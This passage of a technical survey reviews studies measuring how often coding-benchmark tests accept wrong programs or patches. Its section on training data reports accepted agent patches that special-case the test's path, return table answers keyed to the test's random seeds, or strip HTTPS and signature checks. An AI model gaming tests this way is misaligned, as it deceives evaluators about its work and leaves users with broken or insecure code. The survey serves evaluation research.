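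He and colleagues also report a false positive rate for tests written without a known correct solution, using 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample programs each. The rate was 32.5% when a model wrote 20 complete tests, inputs and outputs together. It was 17.7%, with about half as many tests, when the model wrote ten edge cases, one input of maximum size, and a slow but simple solution to compute the outputs. The two methods rejected similar shares of correct programs (2.6% and 2.2%). In the first method, the model had to work out each output itself, so it kept the inputs small, and slow programs passed.

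### Programs made wrong on purpose

Ordinary sampling yields only the mistakes a model happens to make. To control the mix for the benchmarks described earlier, Ficek and colleagues prompted GPT-4o both for correct solutions and for solutions that are wrong or partly wrong. They kept about five per problem, spread as evenly as possible by the share of tests passed (roughly 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Where the model's solutions weren't varied enough, they wrote some by hand.

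In the two extended benchmarks, exactly one solution in five passes every test, so 80% of the pool is wrong by design. The share of accepted programs that are wrong, when measured on this pool, therefore can't be applied to the programs a model would normally write. The even spacing also leaves out most near-misses. A weak suite is likely to accept a program that fails one test in a hundred, but the procedure tends to select one that fails a quarter of them. The design suits the purpose of Ficek and colleagues, who wanted to check whether generated tests rank solutions in the right order.

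Mutation testing, an older technique from software engineering, deliberately creates near-misses by making a small change to a correct program, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or `and` with `or`. (CodeContests mutates test inputs, not programs.) The changed program is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant fails it. A mutant that passes every test survives, which points to behaviour that the tests don't check. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If every mutant really is wrong, 1 minus the mutation score is the suite's false-positive rate on those mutants, with no need for a judge or a reader.

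Some mutants aren't wrong, because they behave the same as the original program. Take a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and runs while `i < n`. Changing the condition to `i != n` doesn't change the behaviour as long as n isn't negative. No test can kill this mutant, so its survival looks like a gap in the tests. Suppose 100 mutants include 10 equivalent ones, and the tests kill 80. The false-positive rate appears to be 20%, but the tests missed only 10 of 90 wrong programs, or 11%. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so every mutation study relies on filters that will let some equivalent mutants through or throw out some wrong programs.

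It is also uncertain how well mutants stand in for real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a replication study, finds that for tests written by language models, the correlation between these scores and effectiveness varies substantially depending on whether it is measured within one model's suites, between models, or over all suites together.

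### Editing the reference patch

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks each include a reference patch (the developers' own fix). Its tool, PROBE, edits the reference patch and the functions around it, then keeps the edited versions that still pass every test. *SWE-ABS* (2026) similarly uses mutants of the reference patch.

PROBE makes its edits in two ways. One applies 32 standard mutation operators at random places in the code, up to ten times each. The other gives GPT-5-mini the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and asks for ten versions that resemble mistakes a developer might plausibly make and are likely to pass. The prompt forbids trivial tricks such as returning immediately.

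PROBE then applies several filters meant to remove equivalent versions. It compares the parsed code to discard duplicates and edits that change only comments, formatting or log messages. A language model then judges whether each remaining version is equivalent to the reference patch. Finally, PROBE drops versions that change other files or only rename variables or move code.

Li and colleagues found surviving versions for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The standard operators produced survivors on only 50 tasks, and GPT-5-mini on 380. Of the roughly 5,000 versions the model wrote, 1,915 (about 38%) survived. This share depends on the model's skill at evading the tests as well as on the tests themselves, because GPT-5-mini had seen them and wrote its versions to get past them. It is therefore not simply a false-positive rate, and a model instructed to cheat might produce a higher share of survivors.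 More than half of the survivors from either method changed a condition, which suggests that the tests often check only one side of a branch.

A task from the web framework Django shows how this happens. The developers changed how the function `escape()` writes certain characters, and they updated a second function, `urlize()`, because it reads that output. Their tests check only `escape()`, so PROBE could break the new code in `urlize()` without failing any of them. Trae, an AI coding agent, had already written a patch that changed only `escape()` and left `urlize()` wrong, and the benchmark accepted it.

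The 77% is an affected-problem rate, and it is probably too high. PROBE also tries to write a new test for each gap. The test must pass on the reference patch and fail on at least one survivor. It must also pass on rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave identically, so that it doesn't reject a fix merely for using different variable names. PROBE produced such tests for 211 tasks, or 42% of the benchmark, and two repeat runs gave 203 and 214. For the other 174 tasks with survivors, the edited versions may be equivalent to the reference patch, or GPT-5-mini may have failed to write a good test. Li and colleagues suggest that leftover equivalent versions would make their analysis more conservative, but they would inflate the 77%, because a task whose only survivors are equivalent would count as having weak tests even if its tests are adequate. Even the 42% assumes that a patch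 is wrong if it behaves differently from the reference patch, and an issue can often have more than one acceptable fix.

Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading coding agents to see whether the gaps matter for real submissions. The new tests rejected 329 (8.5%) of the roughly 3,850 patches that the original tests had accepted, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches by hand and judged them invalid, though they noted one ambiguous case. Tests based on GPT-5-mini's edits rejected 317 of the 329, and tests based on the standard operators rejected 38, with some overlap.

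If nearly all of PROBE's rejections are correct, 8.5% is a lower bound on the share of patches that are wrong. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost, a tool that writes tests from the issue and the code. Its tests rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Together the two tools rejected 444 patches, or 11.5%. Because they overlapped so little, there are probably many wrong patches that neither caught.

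## Re-testing accepted programs with stronger tests

Li and colleagues finished by running their new tests on patches that the benchmark had already accepted. Other researchers have built whole studies on that step, running added tests on accepted programs and counting how many fail. Nobody has to label the programs beforehand, and each program that fails comes with a test that anyone can rerun to see the failure.

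Re-testing covers only accepted programs, so it gives the share of those programs that are wrong or, if the study counts problems, the share of problems for which the suite accepted a wrong program. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires the number of wrong programs that the suite rejected.

### When the count is a lower bound

Added tests catch only some of the wrong programs, so the count should come out too low. Let A be the number of accepted programs, W the number of those that are wrong, and r the share of the wrong ones that the new tests catch. The tests then flag r·W programs, which can't exceed W. This holds only if the new tests never reject a correct program. If they reject a share e of the correct ones, then

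programs newly rejected = r·W + e·(A − W)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted programs are wrong and the new tests catch 60% of the wrong ones. If e = 0, the tests flag 30 programs, so at least 30 are wrong. If e = 4%, they also flag 38 of the 950 correct programs. The total of 68 is more than the true 50, and over half of the flagged programs are correct. Correct programs usually far outnumber wrong ones in an accepted pool, so a few bad tests can turn a lower bound into an overestimate.

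Each new test therefore needs its own check. On a contest problem, a test is bad if its input breaks a rule in the statement or if its expected output is wrong. In repository work, a test is bad if it fails on the developers' own fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote failed in this way. A test that passes on the fix is also bad if it requires behaviour that the issue doesn't specify, which is harder to detect.

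### Random tests on AtCoder

The largest of the contest audits is the 2023 study by Liu and others. Its random tests exposed wrong accepted solutions on 43.1% of the AtCoder problems it covered. According to Hort and Moonen, the team later released 3,043 of the wrong programs as a dataset called TrickyBugs. At least 0.56% of the 541,552 solutions the study examined were therefore wrong. The programs in TrickyBugs are harder to catch than ordinary rejected submissions, since each of them passed a test suite that experts wrote.

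Liu's team settled disagreements between programs by majority vote. Xie and colleagues point out that the team did not then certify each finding, so some of the 43.1% could come from bad tests. Random tests also miss many wrong programs. Xie and colleagues compared suites on 26,682 AtCoder submissions with known wrong answers or crashes. Random inputs, at most 50 per problem, caught 82.7% of them, and the official tests caught 93.6%. Bad tests would raise the 43.1% and missed programs would lower it, but we can't tell from the published figure alone which effect is larger.

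### Five agents and a chain of checks

Xie and colleagues re-tested accepted programs on AtCoder, using AI coding agents to write the tests and a separate check for each way a finding could be false. For each of 106 problems with a single correct output for each input, they took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions that compile, or all of them if there were fewer. These 20,375 submissions are 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to those problems. Xie and colleagues don't extrapolate to the whole site because the submissions are the earliest ones, not a random sample.

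An agent sees the problem statement and one accepted solution, then writes up to 50 test inputs by any method. It never sees the official tests or the submissions it is auditing, so it can't tailor its inputs to either. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, took a median of about 13 minutes per problem, and its tests exposed the 589 wrong submissions reported earlier.

The expected output for each input comes from a vote among eight accepted human solutions. The solution the agent saw is one of the eight, but it can't form a majority by itself. Xie and colleagues found that a single reference solution would have revealed 92.5% of the 589 failures, and three would have revealed all of them.

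A vote can still be wrong if several voters make the same mistake, so the team ran a larger vote among 80 accepted submissions. Where the majority agreed with the flagged submission, they dropped the flag. For disputes that voting couldn't settle, they used brute-force programs, which try every possibility and are too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust on small inputs. On one problem, a model-written reference solver was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the submissions it was meant to check, and brute force showed that both were wrong.

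The last check is a validator, which a model writes from the problem statement alone. The team uses a validator only if it accepts every official input and rejects an empty one. Because a validator that is too lax creates false findings, while one that is too strict only hides real ones, the team tested whether the validators were too lax. They gave them 354 malformed inputs and 62 subtler ones, such as a permutation with a repeated number, and the validators accepted none.

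The table follows Codex's findings through these checks.

| Check | Submissions removed | Submissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's tests show a wrong answer or crash that the official tests don't | | 746 |
| The official tests catch the submission as too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure doesn't repeat on a rerun | 7 | 729 |
| The larger vote sides with the submission | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differ only by floating-point rounding | 15 | 589 |

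Of the 729 failures that repeated, 140 (19%) were measurement errors, nearly all from the one problem with faulty expected outputs. The validator removed nothing from Codex's list but removed many submissions from the other agents' lists. The 1,094 submissions that failed only on invalid inputs outnumber the 906 confirmed failures across all five agents, although invalid inputs made up less than 4% of any agent's tests. One invalid input can break many correct programs at once, because they all rely on the rule it violates. Some of the 1,094 may be wrong for other reasons, but the team didn't look for valid inputs that break them.

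After these checks, independently written programs solved the inputs behind all 589 findings again and produced the expected output each time. One of the researchers also judged 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none, so the share of false findings is probably below 1.9%, or about 17 submissions. The 906 findings (4.4% of the sample) are therefore about as firm a lower bound as this design can give.

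The comparison between agents shows how many wrong programs a single search can miss. Among the 26,682 submissions described above, Codex's tests caught 93% of the wrong ones, which AtCoder had rejected. But they caught at most 589 of the 906 wrong submissions that AtCoder had accepted, or 65%. A suite's score on known bugs is therefore a poor guide to how many subtle ones it will find.

### Tests aimed at one program

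An agent can also look for an input that breaks the program. In *CodeHacker*, the agent reads a submission, tries small inputs in a sandbox to confirm a suspected bug, and then writes a generator for a full-sized test. Some inputs come from a module that attacks one specific weakness, such as a hash function with fixed parameters, where two different strings can have the same hash.

The experiment targets submissions that the official judge rejected but the tests of *CodeContests+* accept. It therefore measures how weak the dataset's tests are, using the judge's verdict as the truth. Before trying to break any submission, the agent tests its own validator on illegal inputs and on unusual legal ones. It also tests the checker on wrong outputs and on unusual correct ones, and fixes whatever fails. People intervened on fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones where checking an answer itself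 requires a difficult algorithm.

Across 2,000 problems, the added tests cut the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 3.7% for those with one correct output, and from 16.0% to 4.0% for those with several. The agent wrote these tests against submissions that the old tests had missed, so the new rates probably make the suite look better than it is, as AetherCode's perfect score does. Removing invalid inputs slightly raised the measured false-positive rate, from 17.8% to 17.9% on the problems with several correct outputs, because a few wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

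Codeforces contestants have for years earned points by submitting an input that breaks a rival's solution after it has passed the preliminary tests. Hort and Moonen counted about a million such "hacks", of which about 393,000 succeeded. In 15.4% of the attempts the input broke the problem's rules, so tests written by people need a validity check as much as those written by models. The Hort and Moonen dataset has 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems. It leaves out about 105,000 successful ones because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs, which are the most likely to defeat slow programs. Contestants also choose whom to attack, so the hacks can supply strong tests but can't show how often the preliminary tests accept wrong programs.

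### New tests for functions and repositories

In 2023, EvalPlus extended re-testing to benchmarks of short Python functions. It had ChatGPT write test inputs and then mutated them to produce many more, as Hort and Moonen describe. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests.

Repository tasks are harder to extend because a new test has to sit in the right file, import the right parts of the project and call the changed function properly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o narrow down where the tests should go, first to a file, then to a function, then to lines, before writing any. The team ran the tests on the reference patch and on every patch that SWE-bench had accepted. When an accepted patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers read the test and the patch and decided whether the original tests had a gap.

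One example comes from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function crashed on missing data. The original test has values missing from both x and y, while the new test has a value missing only from x. An accepted patch by an IBM agent removes missing values from each list separately, so on the new test the lists end up with different lengths and the function raises an error.

Yu and colleagues found gaps in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same benchmark. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite. The shares across all tasks are lower, because these percentages leave out tasks where the researchers found no gap. Their total of 345 wrong patches also includes some that they caught by fixing the program that reads test results from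 the log. It misread test names when a result ran over two lines, so some failed tests weren't counted, and a suite could accept wrong patches even when its tests were good. Yu and colleagues don't report what share of their new tests rejected good code, and they relied on the manual review to remove those tests.

*SWE-ABS* reports a much larger effect. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. A second pass loosens tests tied to incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The tool then finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and adds tests for any that no test reaches. Finally, a model writes variants of the reference patch, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the original. The tool adds a test when a wrong variant passes, and marks a test as too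 strict when an equivalent variant fails it.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. GPT-5's first set of tests, before the two later stages, rejected patches on 190 tasks.

Despite the safeguards against overly strict tests, the team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found tests overfitted to the reference patch on 53 of them. They report this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that rate counts all 500 tasks, including about half where the new tests rejected nothing. Among tasks where the new tests rejected anything, about one in five had overfitted tests. The team repaired these tests before computing the 19.8%. Leaving the 53 tasks out instead gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%, which is the safer figure because nearly a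 quarter of the rejections behind the 19.8% depend on repaired tests.

A Django task shows how hard it is to decide whether a test is fair. The task is to pass the PostgreSQL password to a subprocess through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the reference patch converts the password to a string. The new test uses a password that isn't a string, and 25 accepted patches fail it. *SWE-ABS* counts them as wrong, but its summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the patches correct.

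### Tests written after reading each patch

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, tried to resolve this by starting from the task description. For each accepted patch, an agent breaks the description into separate requirements and notes which ones the original tests cover. It then searches the patch for code that no test runs, tricks aimed at the tests, and ordinary mistakes, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test has to pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent judges the test against the description alone and discards it if it requires something the description doesn't.

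In one case, a task asks for assignment to array slices with a negative step, as in a[::-1] = b. The original tests always assign from a separate array. The accepted patch gives the wrong result when reversing an array into itself, because it overwrites the array while still reading from it. In another case, the original tests check that a compressed snapshot is smaller than a baseline. The accepted patch cuts the data to one byte less than the baseline, so the file can't be decompressed.

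Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches, or 34.4%, across five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Rejected by the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |

DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid weak tests, accounts for 80% of the rejections. Without it, the pooled rate would be 18.6%.

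These rates also depend on how Yao and colleagues treat requirements that a task description implies but doesn't state, for example that a file path can contain a colon. If most of the models that solved the task miss such a requirement, the researchers blame the description and don't count the patches as wrong. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, all the patches came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with two attempts per task, so if both attempts miss an implied requirement, neither counts as wrong. The 7.6% may be low partly for this reason.

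A smaller version of the audit gives some idea of how often the tests reject acceptable code. It audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the other patches for that task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 of 2,931 accepted patches, compared with 1,265 for the full audit. The full audit had rejected only 49% of those 1,863. Either the full audit missed hundreds of wrong patches, or many of the shared tests require more than a reasonable reader would infer from the task description. Yao and colleagues favour the second explanation and blame unclear descriptions. But most of the shared tests had passed the same two checks as those in the full audit, so the full audit's 34.4% may also include patches that people would accept.

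Rajan found a much lower rate on DeepSWE, where a model-based review judged only 12 of 1,344 accepted leaderboard patches wrong, less than 1%. The methods differ and the patches may too, but the gap between 1% and 43.5% is too wide to treat the higher figure as a lower bound. People would need to judge a random sample of the rejected patches, as Xie and colleagues did for AtCoder.

SWE-bench Verified is the best place to compare methods, because four sets of new tests have now re-tested patches that its suite accepted.

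| New tests | Accepted patches from | Patches re-tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, rerun by the *SWE-ABS* team | 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | 30 leading agents | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Li and colleagues | ten leading agents | about 3,850 | 329 (8.5%) |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |

The first two rows use the same patches and the same original suite, but their results differ by a factor of 20, so a re-testing rate depends at least as much on the new tests as on the old ones. I would put more weight on the two middle figures than on either extreme, because Li and colleagues' hand check of rejected patches supports their figure, and Yao and colleagues' rule for implied requirements errs towards accepting patches. Still, neither figure measures the true share.

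### Errors that no added test reaches

A re-test that finds no wrong programs is weak evidence that a suite is sound. On 32 of the 106 AtCoder problems, every accepted submission also passed Codex's tests. Some of those problems may have excellent official tests, while for others both the official tests and Codex's may have missed wrong programs.

*CodeHacker* directly measures how many wrong programs a search can miss, because the official judge had already rejected all of its targets. The best model it tried, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of them, and the same model without extended reasoning broke 23.8%. Without the true labels, a study using the better setting would have counted about a third of these wrong programs as correct.

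Without such labels, the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong programs, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The four other agents in the AtCoder audit found 459 of Codex's 589 wrong submissions, or 78%. If they also found 78% of all the wrong submissions in the sample, then their total of 776 implies about 1,000, compared with the 906 confirmed. This assumes that the agents' searches are independent, but language models probably overlook many of the same bugs, so the real number is likely to be higher.

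The same blind spot can inflate the scores of test sources. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues compared six sources of tests on 41 recent Codeforces problems, using 63 wrong programs written by language models. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95.2% of these programs, and the next best source caught 80.9%. Because the experiment included only programs that failed tests from at least one of the six sources, the 95.2% leaves out every wrong program that all six missed, though the comparison between sources is still informative.

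Adding more tests cannot expose some errors, because the expected behaviour comes from a reference solution. If the developers' own fix omits something the issue asks for, the fix will fail any test for that requirement, and researchers will discard the test as faulty. A patch with the same omission will then pass all the remaining tests. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that it doesn't occur in their benchmarks.

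## Comparing accepted patches with a reference patch

Repository tasks have no archive of rejected submissions like those from programming contests, because a bug report in Django or sympy usually ends with one merged fix. They also lack a stricter set of hidden tests, because the developers' tests are the suite being measured. Researchers therefore have to use the reference patch as the standard of correctness. They run it and an accepted patch on the same inputs and look for different behaviour, which software engineers call differential testing.

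When an accepted patch differs from the reference patch, someone still has to decide whether it is wrong, and the published rates depend heavily on how they decide. Like re-testing, these comparisons give the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

### Finding inputs on which two patches differ

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified from three coding tools: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

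SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so an accepted patch can break something that another file tests. Wang and colleagues began by running every existing test file in the repository on both patches and looking for tests that the reference patch passed and the accepted patch failed. They reran those tests 20 times on the reference patch to discard unstable ones, and they ignored tests of coding conventions such as trailing whitespace. In all, 68 accepted patches (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. One of them, for a Django issue about session data, encoded the data in a way that an existing decoding function couldn't read.

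Their tool, PatchDiff, looks for errors that the developers' tests miss. It first chooses which functions to test. A patch often changes code deep inside a library, so PatchDiff runs the existing tests under each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to the changed code. The first function in the chain that isn't part of the tests becomes a target. Developers call that function directly in their tests, so they probably have clear expectations of how it should behave. PatchDiff keeps the targets with the shortest chains, up to ten per patch.

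PatchDiff then gives GPT-4o mini the target function, both patches, the surrounding code and an example chain of calls for each patch. The model reasons about how each patch affects the function and writes ten test files that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. If tests in a file fail under both patches, the model is given the results on the reference patch and has two attempts to repair the tests. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the code through some other function and runs the rest 20 times under each patch. A test counts only if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

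PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. To see how many were wrong, the researchers sampled 77 of the 260 and read the issue, the code and the test results for each. One researcher labelled the patches and discussed unclear cases with another. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the other 51.

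CodeStory's patch for a sympy issue is clearly wrong. The library raises an error when a point has imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation off it also raised the error for ordinary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so the library accepts imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. PatchDiff's test creates an imaginary point with evaluation off, and only the reference patch raises the error. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches broke other behaviour in this way. Six fixed only part of the issue, three made unrelated changes, and two contained plain coding mistakes.

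The undecided cases look more like one from matplotlib, where the issue was that figures couldn't be saved with Python's pickle module. When a saved figure is loaded, the accepted patch leaves its canvas empty, while the reference patch keeps the canvas available. It's unclear from the issue which behavior is right.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. They apply the 28.6% from the sample to all 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged, which gives 74, and add 23 that it didn't flag but that failed the developers' tests. Because the sample is small, it is compatible with anything from about 8% to 14%. The estimate also counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be 31%.

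### Patches that were used as training data

Rajan made a similar comparison on patches already used to train a model. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the November 2026 version covers three training sets. The largest comparison uses SWE-smith, a tool that creates repair tasks by planting a bug in a working repository. A language model writes the bug report, and the reference fix reverses the planted bug. The tool's developers released 5,016 records of an agent solving such tasks, which they had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept a record only if its patch passed the task's tests.

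Rajan extracted the submitted patch from 3,973 records. Of these, 280 matched the reference fix and 3,693 didn't. Rajan then took one non-matching patch per task from 12 repositories and got a usable result for 873 of them.

Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks whether the issue describes each one. The script runs twice on the reference patch, to find and drop inputs whose results change between runs, and then once on the accepted patch. If the two patches differ on an input the issue describes, a model sees the issue, both patches and the results in a separate prompt, and judges whether the difference makes the accepted patch wrong. This review can remove patches from the set suspected of being wrong but can't add any.

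Each way of counting gives a different rate:

| What counts as wrong | SWE-smith (873 patches) | R2E-Gym (485 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| A different result on any tested input | 530 (60.7%) | about 76% |
| A different result on an input the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| At least one of two model reviews says wrong | 92 (10.5%) | not reported |
| The first review says wrong | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |
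| Both reviews say wrong | 56 (6.4%) | 25 (5.2%) |

The highest rate in the SWE-smith column is more than nine times the lowest, although the patches and tests are the same. Rajan's headline figure of 6.9% excludes patches that match the reference, and including them would lower it by roughly half a percentage point.

Some of the 60 patches are wrong under any interpretation. One special-cases the exact path the test uses. Another checks for the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. A third removes the HTTPS and signature checks from a login endpoint. For 55 of the 60, Rajan also obtained a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the accepted patch. Such a test proves that the two patches behave differently, but it adds little evidence that the accepted one is wrong, because the difference could be harmless.

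The evidence that patches were wrong therefore comes from reviews, all done by models. Opus 5.5 first classified the 169 flagged patches as 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing those verdicts, classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The two reviews agreed on 79% of the patches, compared with about 49% expected by chance. A fresh instance of Opus 5.5 then reviewed 40 randomly chosen patches and agreed with the first review on 90% of them and with the second on 88%.

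This shows the verdicts are fairly stable, but models from one family wrote the scripts and gave every verdict, so the reviewers may share a misreading. No person labelled any of the 169 cases. That is few enough for people to review, as in the AtCoder audit, and a human review would be more informative than adding a fourth model.

The R2E-Gym column comes from 3,231 records used to train another coding model, R2EGym-32B. Rajan compared patches from five of its repositories. The reference patches here are real commits, which leave more room for different implementations than the reversed bugs in SWE-smith. That probably explains why more patches differ only on inputs the issue doesn't describe (59%, against 41% for SWE-smith). The share judged wrong is similar. One of the wrong patches sets a cookie for every subdomain, which the option in question is meant to prevent.

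Rajan found a lower rate of wrong patches, 9 of 384 (2.3%), in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection of patches that earned a reward. This count required more evidence, though, because two models had to flag a patch as wrong before a stricter review confirmed it. Counting every patch that only one model flagged would raise the rate to 4.4%. Two of the nine patches passed because the tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue could still earn the reward.

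The same strict procedure produced the low rate on DeepSWE mentioned earlier, 12 wrong patches among 1,344. Before any review, 542 of those patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models agreed that 47 of the 542 were wrong, and the final review kept 12 of those. Yao and colleagues' tests rejected 43.5% of accepted patches on the same benchmark. The patches weren't the same, but the similar percentages suggest that the two studies found differences about equally often, and that the main disagreement was over which ones to count as errors.

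### When a difference is not an error

An issue often has several valid fixes. For two thirds of the patches Wang and colleagues sampled, the issue didn't include enough detail to choose between the accepted patch and the reference. An accepted patch may handle an extra special case, or return an empty value where the reference raises an error, and users might be happy with either patch. The top row of the table is therefore weak evidence of how many patches are wrong.

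Rajan counts only inputs that the issue describes. This removes most of the valid variation, but it also removes regressions, where a patch fixes the issue and breaks something else. Half of the wrong patches in Wang and colleagues' sample were regressions. In the SWE-smith comparison, 361 patches differed only on inputs that the issue doesn't describe, and nobody reviewed them. If 5% of those were wrong, the rate would rise from 6.9% to 8.9%. Rajan calls the 169 flagged patches an upper bound, but this bound covers only errors on inputs that the issue describes and the scripts tested.

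Running the original, unpatched program on the same inputs would help. If its output matches the reference patch's but not the accepted patch's, the accepted patch has changed behavior that the developers left alone. That wouldn't prove an error, but it would give reviewers a much shorter list of likely regressions.

The reference patch can also depart from the issue. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases that the first review called harmless, the accepted patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference patch did, because the model-written report didn't quite match the planted bug. Real commits have a similar problem, since developers often include changes that the issue doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues judged four of the flagged patches correct. Two had been flagged only because of irrelevant changes in the reference patch, and the other two because PatchDiff's tests used inputs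 for which the program has no defined behaviour. Reading the issue alongside both patches, as both studies did, is the right way to handle these cases.

Random output is easier to handle, but the number of reruns matters. Suppose a function returns two items in random order, with each order equally likely. Two runs on the reference patch will agree half the time, and the accepted patch will then differ half the time, so a quarter of such inputs would pass Rajan's filter as apparent differences. A test that depends on the same random order has about one chance in a million of passing 20 times in a row, so PatchDiff would almost never keep it. Rajan's first review listed ordering and random draws among the reasons for calling differences harmless, and a few more runs would have removed some of the work of that review.

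The studies also miss real differences. Rajan's scripts test each patch on at most a dozen inputs, and PatchDiff relies on GPT-4o mini, a small model by 2025 standards.

The 11.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the 5% to 10% in the two older training sets seem more useful than any rate based on raw differences. People made the judgements behind the 11.0%, but they left most cases undecided. The models behind the 5% to 10% decided nearly every case, but nobody has checked their decisions.

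### Pools of correct and incorrect patches

Repository tasks used to lack a pool of attempts, but coding agents now produce attempts in bulk. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches from many models for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They ran the official tests on each patch and labelled 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect, about 45 and 89 per task. They removed near-copies, and where a task still had more than 128 patches in either group, they kept 128 from that group that differed as much as possible.

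The purpose is to grade tests that coding agents write from the issue. The pool has both correct and incorrect patches, so the researchers can compute a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, which they average over tasks. They also count the tasks where a suite fails on the original program, passes on the reference patch, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one.

| Who wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with everything right |
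|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests have a false-positive rate of at most 11.4%, counting runs that gave no clear result against the tests. They also reject up to half of the correct patches. They rejected every incorrect patch on 47.7% of the tasks, so the affected-problem rate could be as high as 52%. The tasks are harder than average because Lu and colleagues removed those on which test-writing agents consistently reproduced the bug.

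These results bear on the earlier re-testing studies, which generally kept a new test if it passed on the reference patch. That check is necessary, but it does little to prevent a test from rejecting other valid fixes. For example, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's suites is for an issue in the web server Caddy, which won't start when a global setting lists several addresses. The suite correctly fails on the original program and passes on the reference patch. However, it ignores the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and requires an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Across the pool of patches for this task, the suite accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones.

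SWEPatchTest can't measure how good the official tests are, because they supply its labels. Lu and colleagues tried to limit labelling errors by having a model screen every task for weak official tests and then reviewing the results by hand. The screen kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, even though Yao and colleagues' results and Rajan's were far apart on that benchmark. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.3% of the patches labelled correct. The tests may be far too strict, or some of those patches may be wrong, and the labels can't distinguish the two.

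### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can judge a patch without relying on the project's tests or the reference patch. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and didn't know which patches came from models. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

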